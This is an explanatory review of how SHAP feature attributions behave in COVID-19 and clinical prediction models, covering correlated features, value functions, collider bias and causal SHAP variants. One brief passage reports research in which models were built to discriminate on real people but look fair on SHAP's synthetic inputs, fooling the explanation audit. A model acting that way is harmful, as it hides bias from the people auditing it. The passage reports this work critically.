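Such hybrids arise easily in COVID-19 data. Girardi and colleagues split age into bands, each with its own yes-or-no feature. Marginal SHAP can then combine a patient in their eighties with a background person in their thirties into a hybrid that belongs to two age bands or to none. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a feature computed from two others, X3 = X1·X2, an equation that almost every hybrid violates. Boosted trees are less prone to extreme predictions than some other models because each tree outputs one of a few fixed numbers, but the sum of those numbers for an impossible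 patient may still be unlike any prediction for a real one.

This weakness can also be exploited deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on a protected characteristic when they scored real people but not when they scored the hybrids that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair. There is no need to suspect a COVID-19 research team of this, but it shows how much an explanation can depend on the model's scores for combinations of features that no patient has.

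In the CRP example, marginal SHAP uses a real but unusual combination of values too often. Only 10% of patients with high CRP have low ferritin, yet marginal SHAP fills in low ferritin half the time.

### Which value function is right?

The best argument for marginal SHAP is that a model is a calculation whose inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the patient's body. Janzing and colleagues therefore argue that one should test what an input does by setting it to a value and leaving the other inputs as they would otherwise have been. Setting the CRP input to "high" doesn't raise the ferritin input, so there is no reason to adjust ferritin. This requires no medical knowledge of how the features affect each other. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's independence assumption, which they offered as a shortcut, gave the right quantity, and later attempts to improve it were mistakes.

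Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for conditional SHAP by treating the value of a coalition as the best guess at the model's prediction for someone who knows only those features. The conditional average is the best guess in that it has the smallest expected squared error. Someone who knows that ferritin is high and still assumes a 50% chance of high CRP ignores the correlation between the two and makes a worse guess. Aas and colleagues therefore warn that Kernel SHAP may give "a completely wrong answer" when features are highly dependent.

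Both teams ran experiments in which their preferred method was more accurate. Aas and colleagues simulated three features whose correlation ranged from 0 to 0.98, trained a linear model on 2,000 cases, explained 100 new cases and repeated this ten times. Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but once the correlation passed 0.05, all their conditional methods came closer to the true values. Janzing and colleagues took 10,299 records of smartphone sensor data, picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Marginal SHAP came closer to the true attributions than conditional SHAP did.

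The two results are compatible because the teams defined the true values differently. Aas and colleagues calculated them from conditional averages. Janzing and colleagues used the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal SHAP value of a linear model. Each experiment shows that a method designed for one definition estimates those values more accurately than a method designed for another, but neither experiment can show which definition is right.

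Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal SHAP a "catch-22". Conditional SHAP needs a model of how all the features relate to each other, and its results change with which features are included. Marginal SHAP depends on the model's outputs for people who could not exist. They conclude that Shapley values are a poor general measure of feature importance and advise against using them outside narrow settings where the numbers have a clear meaning.

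Chen and colleagues reply that each version of SHAP suits a different purpose. Their loan experiment favoured marginal SHAP, which is "true to the model", while a second experiment favoured conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data". The second experiment used real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes plus random noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 real genes near the top, because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated gene. A biologist looking for genes to study next would prefer that list. Apart from the noise, though, the simulated response depended only on the measured genes, so the experiment doesn't cover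 the case where an unmeasured cause drives both a gene and the outcome.

In *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) argue that marginal SHAP is not simply "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is not simply "true to the data". In their example, a model adds a cholesterol score and a blood sugar score with equal weight. A patient scores 0 on both, but the cohort averages 0.5 for cholesterol and 1.5 for blood sugar, so the marginal SHAP values are −0.5 and −1.5. The threefold difference comes from the cohort, not the model. Conditional SHAP still explains the model's output, so if the model has missed a relationship between a feature and the disease, conditional SHAP will miss it too.

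They recommend starting from the clinical question. Marginal SHAP roughly estimates how much the predicted risk of a random member of the cohort would change, on average, if we gave that person this patient's value for one feature after copying some of the patient's other values. Conditional SHAP compares two groups of real people who share some of the patient's characteristics, one of which also shares the patient's value for that feature.

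Ter-Minassian and colleagues show how choosing the wrong kind of SHAP value can hide bias, using a model that recommends surgery to men and never to women. Men are also more likely to be medically eligible for the operation. Marginal SHAP correctly gives sex all the credit and eligibility none. Conditional SHAP gives eligibility some of the credit, which makes the model look fairer than it is. But a marginal value of zero for sex doesn't prove that a model is fair. If the model multiplies sex by eligibility and everyone in the background data is male, sex gets zero although the model uses it.

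Marginal SHAP is the better choice for a doctor who wants to know why a COVID-19 model flagged a patient, because the question is about the model itself. Conditional SHAP comes closer to showing a research team which blood tests carry information about severity, because a marginal ranking can place a useful test low when the model relies on a closely correlated one instead. Neither version identifies causes, which doctors need to know to justify a treatment, and Ter-Minassian and colleagues prefer the causal variants of SHAP for that purpose.

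### Rankings that change with the model

Correlated features also allow very different models to predict about equally well, and each model has its own SHAP ranking. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2024), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, tested this on 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained four models on the same ten features to identify who had had a heart attack, with 20% of the people held out for testing. The models had similar accuracy. Body mass index ranked third in the boosted trees, seventh in a support vector machine (a model that draws a boundary between the two groups), and last in both the logistic regression and a single decision tree. The rankings of alcohol consumption and waist-hip ratio also varied.

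The experiment's test set had only 300 people, too few to show small differences in accuracy between the models. The article also states that all four models agreed on the top three features, which can't be right if body mass index was third in one and last in two others. The wider pattern is still believable, but it doesn't show that SHAP made a mistake, since SHAP should give body mass index no credit in a model that ignores it. Reading any one of the four rankings as a ranking of causes of heart attacks would be a mistake.

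Girardi and colleagues found the same thing in COVID-19 data on a much larger scale. Of their 110,996 patients, 13,914 were admitted to hospital within 28 days of diagnosis. The models had 1,573 features, most of them laboratory values and vital signs in different time intervals. A random forest (the average of many decision trees) and a neural network predicted admission about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.79 for admitted patients. F1 combines the share of flagged patients who were admitted with the share of admitted patients who were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

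The random forest and the neural network shared only 12 of the 35 features with the largest SHAP values in each model. Laboratory values and vital signs made up 60% of the random forest's list and 6% of the neural network's. A doctor would conclude from the first list that the prediction rests on blood tests and vital signs, and from the second that it rests on diagnoses and symptoms.

To imitate a general practitioner's surgery, the researchers then dropped acute diagnoses such as pneumonia and a few specialised tests. F1 scores fell only to 0.80 and 0.77, because the remaining features carried much of the same information. The lists became less similar, with laboratory values and vital signs making up 71% of one and 6% of the other. When the researchers instead removed everything recorded in the last day before admission, most laboratory values disappeared and the overlap between the lists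 rose to 25 of 35 features.

Part of the rise from 12 to 25 shared features comes from drawing on a smaller pool. Two random lists of 35 would share about one feature if drawn from all 1,573, but about 16 if drawn from the 77 that were not laboratory values or vital signs. The overlap of 12 from the full set is therefore far above chance. Girardi and colleagues call for caution with importance scores, but they also recommend SHAP as a method that can handle correlation. At best that is true of conditional SHAP, and their own results are evidence against relying on it.

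Blood calcium had the highest SHAP ranking in all four models in *Prediction of individual COVID-19 diagnosis using baseline demographics and lab data*, which used 38 features of adults in a New York health system. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one algorithm. But three of the four models were tree-based, and all four learned from the same 12,476 patients, so they would share any peculiarity of those patients. The study also notes that low calcium goes together with low haemoglobin and low counts of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Both also ranked highly, so calcium's lead over them depends partly on how the models and SHAP divided the information the three share.

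### What a variance inflation factor rules out

A common way to check for correlation is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. For feature j it is

VIFⱼ = 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

where Rⱼ² is the share of the feature's variance that a linear regression on all the other features explains. A feature with no linear relationship to the others has a VIF of 1. Common warning levels are 5 and 10, which correspond to an R² of 0.8 and 0.9. The name comes from linear regression, where the VIF is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of a feature's coefficient.

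A high variance inflation factor (VIF) reveals redundancy that pairwise correlations may not show, because one feature may be a combination of several others. For example, pulse pressure is systolic minus diastolic blood pressure. If a model includes all three, each is an exact combination of the other two and has an infinite VIF. Low VIFs for all features rule out such exact or near-exact linear redundancy.

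Passing the usual collinearity thresholds doesn't rule out trouble with SHAP. In the CRP and ferritin example, the correlation is 0.8, R² is 0.64 and the VIF is 2.8. Both markers pass, yet the choice of value function moves 40% of the credit from one to the other. In the simulation by Aas and colleagues, Kernel SHAP became less accurate than the conditional methods at a correlation of 0.05, where the VIF is about 1.005. The errors there are surely tiny, but no VIF threshold marks the point at which they start to matter.

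The VIF also misses nonlinear relationships. Kumar and colleagues use the computed feature X3 = X1·X2. If X1 and X2 are independent and have a mean of zero, X3 has no linear correlation with either, so all three features have a VIF of 1, even though X1 and X2 completely determine X3. Marginal SHAP will still create impossible hybrids for almost every patient.

Most importantly, the VIF depends only on the data, not on the model. On the same data, the models 2·X1 and X1 + X2 have the same VIFs but different marginal SHAP values. A study that reports low VIFs has examined how its features correlate, which is half of the third check, but it still has to consider how the remaining correlation affects its SHAP values.

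### Grouping correlated features

If SHAP can't reliably divide credit within a group of features, one solution is to report the group's total. In the CRP example, the two markers' credit adds up to 1 in both versions of SHAP, so a single bar for "inflammation" would be the same in both.

Liu and Ungar (2021), in *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, examined a random forest that predicted survival among participants in a US health survey. When the model used systolic, diastolic and pulse pressure as separate features, all three ranked below a measure of poverty. When pulse pressure was the only blood pressure feature, it ranked third. When the researchers combined all three into one feature, it ranked behind only age and sex. The first ranking alone would have led readers to underestimate how much blood pressure mattered to the model. Liu and Ungar also point out that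 doctors can treat blood pressure but usually can't change diastolic pressure without changing systolic pressure, so the combined feature is closer to something a doctor can act on.

Researchers can group correlated features in three ways. They can add up the features' SHAP values, which is easy but keeps any distortion in them. In the example with two diabetes codes, the codes' conditional values add up to 1.33, whereas diabetes gets 1.5 without the duplicate. Researchers can also treat the group as one player in the game, as *groupShapley* (2021) does, which gives diabetes 1.5. Or they can combine the features before training, as Liu and Ungar did, but the resulting chart then explains a new model, not the original one.

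Liu and Ungar standardised the features in each group and summed them, an approach that needs care with COVID-19 data. In Girardi and colleagues' study, patients who later went into hospital had higher CRP than the others (a median of 7.1 against 5.3) but fewer lymphocytes (1.0 against 1.2). Adding the two without first reversing the sign of one would partly cancel out the signal.

Grouping also works fully only if the groups are independent of one another, and age is related to almost everything else in a COVID-19 model. Someone has to decide which features belong together. Liu and Ungar relied on a clustering of correlations and a medical student's judgement, and separated blood pressure from other cardiovascular risks although the clustering had grouped them. A different student might have chosen different groups and obtained a different ranking.

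### Better estimates, new models and stability checks

Researchers who want conditional SHAP have to estimate how the unknown features behave given the known ones. Aas and colleagues offer four methods. The simplest assumes that all features together follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to many features). Another keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal only to model how the features depend on each other. The third assumes neither and averages over the training patients who most resemble the patient on the known features, giving closer matches more weight. The fourth uses this matching when at most three features are known and one of the normal-based methods otherwise, because close matches become scarce as more features are known.

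All of these are harder to use on a typical COVID-19 model than on a simulation. Yes-or-no diagnoses are far from normally distributed, and the tests covered models with three and ten features, not 38 or 1,573. Chen and colleagues found that the estimates converge more slowly as correlation rises. Their simulated model was f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, where each feature has an average of 0. For a person with the value 1 for every feature, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3 if the features are independent. If the last two features have a correlation of 0.8, the exact conditional values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is fast, but Aas and colleagues found that it could be highly inaccurate when features are dependent.

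Refitting the model can be faster than calculating conditional SHAP values. In the leukaemia experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated features, and marginal SHAP then found more of the real genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Another option is to drop all but one feature from each correlated group. The remaining feature then gets the credit for the whole group, and a reader who doesn't know what the researchers dropped will take its bar in the chart for the effect of one blood test.

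Finally, researchers can measure and report how stable a ranking is. Salih and colleagues recommend comparing several models and describe a score called the normalised movement rate. To calculate it, researchers remove the top feature, retrain the model, check how the order of the remaining features has changed, and repeat. Lower scores mean a more stable ranking. On a survey of 500 airline passengers with 22 correlated features, the boosted trees scored 0.231, the support vector machine 0.273, logistic regression 0.275 and the single decision tree 0.445. A companion method, the modified index position, uses the same procedure to reorder the features, and it moved "ease of online booking" from fifteenth place to fifth.

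The reordered list no longer describes the model the researchers trained, because it draws on a series of models with features missing. A ranking can also be stable and still wrong. If every COVID-19 patient in a hospital's records had blood taken only when they were already very ill, the same tests would rank at the top in every kind of model, and retraining on those records would not reveal why.

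## Can SHAP values show what causes severe COVID-19?

SHAP values alone cannot show what causes severe COVID-19. A SHAP value is the part of the difference between a model's output and its average output that SHAP credits to one feature. It would still describe the model even if features were never correlated. A causal effect is the difference between what happens to a patient after an intervention and what would have happened to the same patient without it. Researchers can calculate SHAP values for any patient whose data they have, but they can only estimate causal effects, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the intervention.

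### Intervening on an input and intervening on a patient

The word "interventional" makes it easy to confuse changing a model's input with changing the real-world variable it represents. In causal inference, intervening on a variable, written do(X = x), means setting it to a value in the real world, overriding whatever normally determines it, and letting the consequences follow. Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, uses the same notation for changing one of the model's inputs. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values* that the other inputs then stay unchanged.

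Suppose a model uses body temperature and heart rate. Bringing down a patient's fever usually slows the heart as well, but changing the model's temperature input from 39.5°C to 37°C leaves the heart rate input unchanged. If the predicted risk drops, that shows how the model uses temperature, but it isn't evidence that treating the fever would help the patient.

### When a model's response reveals a cause

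Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when a model's response to a changed input does reveal a cause. They switch a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1, keep the other features at the patient's values, record the change in predicted risk and average it over many people. They prove that this average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, which means that it acts other than through the other variables in the data. The proof needs four conditions:

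- The associations and independences in the data match the structure of the causal system that produced them.
- The model reproduces the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features.
- The data leave out no variable that belongs to the system.
- No feature is a consequence of the outcome.

COVID-19 records can fail to meet all four conditions. Records of tested or admitted patients fail the first because selecting those patients created some of the associations. A high AUROC doesn't establish the second, since a model can rank patients well and still give wrong probabilities. The third would require knowing, for example, how much virus each person inhaled. The fourth rules out any blood test whose result changed because the patient was already severely ill.

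Even if all four held, a SHAP value would not be a treatment effect. Suppose the invented model of severe COVID-19 described the causes perfectly. Without diabetes, the older man with the disease would have had log-odds of −1.5 instead of 0.5, and a risk of 18% instead of 62%. The effect of diabetes on his log-odds is therefore 2, but its SHAP value is 1.44, because SHAP compares him with an average that already includes some people with diabetes and assigns age part of the interaction between age and diabetes. Anyone who trusts a model to describe causes can get the effect more directly by switching the input and comparing the two predictions.

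Some features, such as age, have no matching intervention. Doctors could lower a patient's C-reactive protein with any of several drugs, each with its own effect on survival.

### A simulation with known causes

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated patients using causal relationships they had chosen, so they could compare a SHAP chart with the true causes. The outcome was kidney disease, but similar causal structures occur in COVID-19 data. In the simulation, smoking caused high blood pressure, which caused kidney disease. Age and diabetes also caused kidney disease, and people with diabetes were more likely to take insulin. Older age and kidney disease both made a hospital stay more likely, and the model used data only from hospital patients.

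The researchers trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated people, using smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin as features but leaving out diabetes. On another 100,000 people simulated in the same way, the model had an AUROC of 0.80 and was well calibrated. They then calculated SHAP values with TreeSHAP, using 5,000 people from the development data as the background.

Insulin was the most important feature, and people who took it had higher predicted risks. In the simulation, insulin has no effect on kidney disease, but people who take it have diabetes, which the model could not otherwise detect. Carriero and colleagues point out that stopping insulin would not prevent kidney disease and would probably harm patients.

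Smoking ranked last, although it was a real cause. It had its effect only by raising blood pressure, so once the model had a patient's blood pressure, smoking added little or no information. The low ranking is correct as a description of the model, and also as a measure of any harm smoking does *besides* raising blood pressure. But a smoker who wants to know whether quitting will help needs the total effect, which the chart doesn't show.

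Older people had lower SHAP values for age, although age raised the risk of kidney disease in the simulated population. This happened because the data covered only people in hospital. Younger patients were more likely to have been admitted for kidney disease, while older patients were there for many other reasons. Older age was therefore associated with less kidney disease among hospital patients, and the model could properly use this association for predictions in a similar hospital.

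Neither the model nor SHAP had made a mistake. Carriero and colleagues conclude that a surprising direction in a SHAP plot doesn't necessarily mean the model is faulty, so doctors can't rely on such plots to judge whether a model makes medical sense. Plausible results can mislead too, and the high ranking of insulin would look plausible to many readers. The simulation doesn't show how often real charts mislead, because the researchers built in all three problems. But ordinary circumstances are enough to cause them: a missing diagnosis, an intermediate step among the features, or data from a single hospital.

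The insulin result also shows a limit of the theorem by Cheng and colleagues. They extend it to systems with unmeasured causes and accept an effect of an unmeasured cause as a stand-in for it. Here, insulin stands in for diabetes. Accepting such stand-ins is reasonable for checking whether a model has identified the right disease, but using them to guide treatment would be dangerous.

### How hospital admission can make asthma look protective

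An invented example shows how large the distortion from selecting patients can be. Of 10,000 people infected with COVID-19, 1,000 have asthma. Asthma has no effect on severity, so 5% of people become severely ill with or without it. Hospitals admit all severe cases. Doctors are more cautious about people with asthma, so they admit 10% of mild cases with asthma and 2% of those without.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
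|---|---|---|
| Infected | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Severe cases, all admitted | 50 | 450 |
| Mild cases | 950 | 8,550 |
| Mild cases admitted | 95 | 171 |
| Severe share of those admitted | 34.5% | 72.5% |

A research team now trains a model on the 766 admitted patients, with asthma as the only feature. An accurate model gives patients with asthma a log-odds of −0.64 and the others 0.97. The average log-odds over all 766 is 0.66. The SHAP value of asthma is therefore −0.64 − 0.66 = −1.3 for patients who have it and 0.97 − 0.66 = +0.3 for those who don't. A beeswarm plot would show asthma as strongly protective.

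The gap between the two groups, 1.61, is the natural logarithm of 5, the ratio of their admission rates for mild cases. It contains no information about asthma itself. If asthma doubled the risk of severe illness to 10%, about 53% of the admitted patients with asthma would be severely ill, and asthma would still look protective. Its SHAP value would reach zero only if asthma raised the risk to about 21%.

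Checking the model on new patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because the same admission rules would produce the same pattern. The model or the chart becomes dangerous when someone uses it to decide which infected people can safely stay at home. The example is not evidence about asthma in reality. In the English records that Williamson and colleagues analysed, severe asthma was associated with a higher rate of death from COVID-19.

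### Collider bias in real COVID-19 data

Hospital admission is a collider in this example, since both asthma and severe illness affect it. Griffith and colleagues argue that COVID-19 research was especially prone to this bias because most datasets consisted of volunteers, people who had been tested, or hospital patients, none of which are random samples. In a hospital sample, anything else that leads to admission tends to become negatively associated with COVID-19.

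COVID-19 testing was selective in UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British volunteers, of whom 1,410 had test data by April 2020. Out of 2,556 characteristics, 811 were associated with whether a person had been tested, including frailty, medication, air pollution, diet and genetic ancestry. Any of these could appear to be linked to COVID-19 among the people tested, even if it had no effect on infection.

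Griffith and colleagues also examined reports that smoking protects people from infection. They assumed that smoking had no effect, that 27% of the population smoked and that only 5% of the sample did. They varied how strongly infection, and its combination with smoking, affected a person's chance of entering the sample. In 40% of the scenarios, selection alone produced at least a twofold association, either harmful or protective. The reported association is therefore weak evidence for a protective effect, although this doesn't prove that selection explains it.

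Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues (2024), in *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, tried to remove the bias from data on COVID-19 patients admitted to a hospital trust in south London. In the first wave, Black patients had a 42% lower risk of death than White patients, contrary to studies of the wider population. Adjusting for age, sex, deprivation and medical history left a hazard ratio of 0.63. The researchers then used national records to estimate how likely people of each ethnic group were to be admitted, separately for those who survived and those who died. They gave more weight to the kinds of patients who were rarely admitted, so that the sample would resemble infected people in general. The hazard ratio rose to 1.06.

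Collider bias is a plausible explanation for the change, but the evidence is not conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the weighted ratio, 0.56 to 2.00, includes the original estimate of 0.63. The researchers also calculated the weights by assuming that 90% of the people who died had been in hospital, while official figures for London suggested 72% to 82%. Correcting this made little difference, but the results changed substantially when the researchers assumed that people from ethnic minorities who died were less likely to have been admitted. They had no direct data on whether this was true.

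Weighting works in the asthma example because the admission rates are known. Counting each admitted mild case with asthma 10 times and each one without asthma 50 times restores the 950 and 8,550 mild cases. A model retrained on the weighted patients gives asthma a SHAP value of zero. A SHAP analysis of the unweighted patients does not show that weights are needed.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Ordinary regression has the same problem. Medical articles often use their second table to list the coefficient of every variable in a regression, and readers are tempted to interpret each one as a causal effect. The epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this the Table 2 fallacy in 2013. Carriero and colleagues explain that a single regression typically meets the assumptions needed to estimate a causal effect for at most one of its variables.

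Different effects need different adjustments. Suppose a study of COVID-19 deaths records age, smoking and lung disease. To estimate the total effect of smoking, researchers should adjust for age but not for lung disease, which is a mediator. To estimate the effect of lung disease, they should adjust for both age and smoking, since both can cause lung disease and death. A regression with all three variables can therefore estimate the effect of lung disease, if there are no other confounders, but not the total effect of smoking.

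The fallacy almost affected pandemic policy. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) reports that policymakers at first took Williamson and colleagues' hazard ratio of 0.89 for current smokers as evidence that smoking was protective. France nearly excluded smokers from its policies for shielding people at high risk.

SHAP would not have helped, because a hazard ratio of 0.89 corresponds to a coefficient of −0.12 on the log scale, so Linear SHAP would give every smoker a negative value. A SHAP chart may even encourage the fallacy more than a table does, because it ranks all the features together, as though they all measured the same kind of effect.

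### Treatments that patients had already received

Most risk models learn from patients whom doctors were already treating. Van Geloven and colleagues describe how this distorts predictions used to choose a treatment, and their examples apply equally to SHAP values.

One is PREDICT, a New Zealand model of the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, based on more than 400,000 people. One of its features is whether a person takes blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic blood pressure of 120, the model gives a risk of 15%. If the medication input is changed to "no", it gives 11%. She should not stop taking it for that reason. People who take the medication often have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but isn't included in the model. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason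 for the treatment is also a cause of the outcome.

Leaving treatment out of the features doesn't solve the problem. Suppose patients with a certain condition would have a 30% risk of dying of COVID-19 without treatment, compared with 15% for everyone else. Doctors give all patients with the condition a drug that halves their risk. Both groups now have a 15% risk, so an accurate model gives the condition a SHAP value of zero. A hospital that concluded the condition was harmless and stopped giving the drug would double these patients' risk.

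Something similar happened with an older pneumonia model, which researchers hoped would identify low-risk patients who could be treated at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that these patients had probably done well because hospitals treated them intensively. Sending them home would have removed the reason for their low risk. Looking at how the model used asthma helped people notice this danger, but only because they did not conclude that asthma itself lowers the risk of death.

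Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers state which treatments their predictions assume. A model meant to guide treatment should estimate each patient's risk under each option. This requires either a randomised trial or causal inference methods and data on why patients received their treatments. Explaining an existing model can't produce these estimates.

### The warning in SHAP's own documentation

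Lundberg himself co-wrote the warning against causal interpretation in SHAP's documentation. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues write that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal". They simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription business, train an XGBoost model to predict who will renew, and compare the SHAP values with the true effects.

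According to the SHAP values, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, and customers with bigger discounts are less likely to. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, encountering one makes renewal less likely, and discounts make it slightly more likely. Both errors arise because the data don't record how much each customer needs the product. Customers who need it use it more, report more bugs and renew. The sales team gives discounts to customers who seem likely to leave, much as doctors give drugs to patients who seem likely to deteriorate.

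Advertising also seems to increase renewals, although it has no effect on them. The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily or have recently upgraded, and the data include both factors. XGBoost favours simple models, so it used advertising as a summary of these real causes.

For advertising, the documentation recommends double machine learning. One model predicts advertising from the possible confounders, and a second predicts renewal from the same confounders. A third model then tests whether the errors of the first two are related. In the simulation, this correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, the same method still gave a large negative effect, because it can only adjust for confounders in the data. Dillon and colleagues conclude that such cases need an experiment or some other source of randomness in who gets what.

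SHAP did get one effect right in the simulation, that of the local economy, which is unrelated to the other features and to anything unmeasured. Few COVID-19 features are like this, though a treatment assigned at random in a trial would be. Sex may come closest among the others, since no illness or treatment determines it. But in a model that also includes heart disease and smoking, SHAP will attribute part of the effect of sex to those features, and a hospital sample can distort the rest.

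### Causal versions of SHAP

Several researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the Shapley calculation. Ordinary Shapley values average over every order in which features can join a coalition. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, so a cause gets credit for its influence through other features. This method needs a partial causal ordering of the features. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), knowing that a single feature causes others is enough to start. Without any causal knowledge, the method gives the ordinary values.

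Heskes and colleagues change the value function instead. Their causal Shapley values are based on what the model would predict, on average, if someone set the known features in the real world and the other features responded. This also requires a causal ordering, which can be partial. Features whose order is unknown form a group, and the user must state whether the correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from the features' influence on each other. The software package *shapr* (2025) takes both the ordering and these assumptions as input.

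The effect of these choices is clearest in a model that does not use one of its two features. Let X1 be a patient's body weight and X2 their blood sugar, both measured from the average, and let the model be f = 2·X2. The patient has X1 = 2 and X2 = 1.5, so the prediction is 3, while the average prediction is 0. People with this body weight have an average blood sugar of 1. The table applies a comparison from Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* to these numbers. Each cell gives the credit for weight, then for blood sugar.

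| Why weight and blood sugar are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight raises blood sugar | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Blood sugar raises weight | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A hidden cause raises both | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Each raises the other | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The data and the model are the same in every row, so marginal and conditional SHAP can't tell the four situations apart. The asymmetric and causal methods can tell some of them apart, but only because the user specifies which situation applies. The asymmetric method gives the same values for a hidden cause as for mutual influence, so it credits weight even where changing a patient's weight would leave blood sugar unchanged. The causal method credits weight only in the two situations where weight affects blood sugar, but its values don't show which of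 the two applies. In the first row, the asymmetric method gives weight all the credit for the blood sugar it causes, while the causal method splits that credit equally. Heskes and colleagues think the better choice may depend on the context. They also show that asymmetric values can change when a user adds a causal link of zero strength, so a harmless mistake in the ordering can affect them.

*Shapley Flow* (2020) assigns credit to the links in a causal graph rather than to the features. In one example, a model predicts whether a person has a high income. Age seems unimportant under three other versions of SHAP, while Shapley Flow shows that it has opposite effects along different links. This explanation is more informative, but it requires a graph of all the links between the features.

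Although these methods use causal knowledge, they explain the model's *prediction*. If the model relies on insulin as a sign of diabetes, setting a patient's insulin use to "yes" raises the prediction, and the methods attribute that increase to insulin. The graph describes how the features affect each other, but it doesn't correct what the model learned about the outcome.

The most recent proposal, *cc-Shapley* by Martin and Haufe (2026), aims to explain the outcome itself. In their main example, doctors test a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose after the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose. At a glucose reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is over 90% for a patient who ate 60 grams of carbohydrates but under 1% for one who ate 110 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates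 lowering the risk of diabetes, which is wrong as a claim about health.

The cc-Shapley method measures how much information a feature provides about the outcome when the other features are set by intervention instead of observed. Setting glucose by intervention breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get a value of zero. Glucose keeps its positive value even though it is a consequence of diabetes, so a positive cc-Shapley value doesn't identify a cause. The method also needs the full causal graph, including the outcome, and assumes no hidden confounders. It fits two models for every feature and every set of other features, and Martin and Haufe tested it with at most eight features.

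None of these methods gives the right answer in the asthma example. There is only one feature, so there is no order to restrict and no other feature that could respond, and the marginal, conditional, asymmetric and causal values of asthma are all −1.3. The cc-Shapley value, calculated on the admitted patients, is about −31 percentage points. The cc-Shapley method can't set the collider, admission, because admission determined who entered the dataset and is not a feature.

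Carriero and colleagues object that the necessary causal graph is rarely available for clinical models with many features. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to solve this in *Causal SHAP* by learning the graph from the data. Their algorithm starts with links between all the variables, removes those that statistical tests don't support and works out the directions of as many remaining links as it can. But data alone often can't settle the direction of a link, as the table of weight and blood sugar illustrates. The standard version of the algorithm also assumes no hidden common causes. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, it would probably link insulin directly to kidney disease.

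In *Causal connections between socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19 in the USA*, Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022) applied causal Shapley values to models of case rates in US counties. They ordered 13 social and economic features by hand, acknowledged that the choice was "quite subjective", and tried several orderings. On the West Coast, the share of people in work was among the top three features under two of the main orderings but not under the third. When the researchers shuffled one ordering 20 times, the three most important features changed little and the others varied more.

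This check is useful and better than reporting a single ordering, but it only tests whether the results depend on the ordering. Confirmed case rates also depend on how many people each county tested, which could be related to income, commuting and ethnicity, and reordering the 13 features would not reveal that.

### SHAP values as a source of hypotheses

A common defence is that SHAP values are only meant to suggest hypotheses for other studies to test. Carriero and colleagues themselves list hypothesis generation among the legitimate uses of explanations. The defence is reasonable if real causes are more common near the top of a SHAP ranking than elsewhere, or if the ranking at least leads researchers to something they would otherwise have missed.

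In the simulations with known answers, SHAP rankings were a poor guide to causes. In the kidney disease model, the top feature was the only one of the four with no effect, and the bottom one was a real cause. In the subscription model, the top three features were discounts, advertising and bug reports. Two had no effect, and the third had a small effect in the opposite direction. Picking features at random would have done at least as well. However, these examples were designed to show failures. In the leukaemia experiment by Chen and colleagues, conditional SHAP ranked many of the genes that truly mattered near the top, but no hidden cause affected both the genes and the drug response. A ranking is therefore a better source of hypotheses when researchers have good reason to think that confounding and selection are weak, which is seldom true of hospital records from 2020.

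A surprising feature can still be useful if researchers ask why it ranks highly. The importance of insulin could lead them to notice that diabetes was missing from the data. Blood calcium ranked first in all four models of COVID-19 diagnosis from New York. Infection may lower calcium, low calcium may make infection more likely, or some other illness may affect both calcium and the chance of being tested. The SHAP values are consistent with all three explanations. Measuring calcium before infection would help distinguish the first from the others. A study that presents the role of calcium as a hypothesis should state that it is one.

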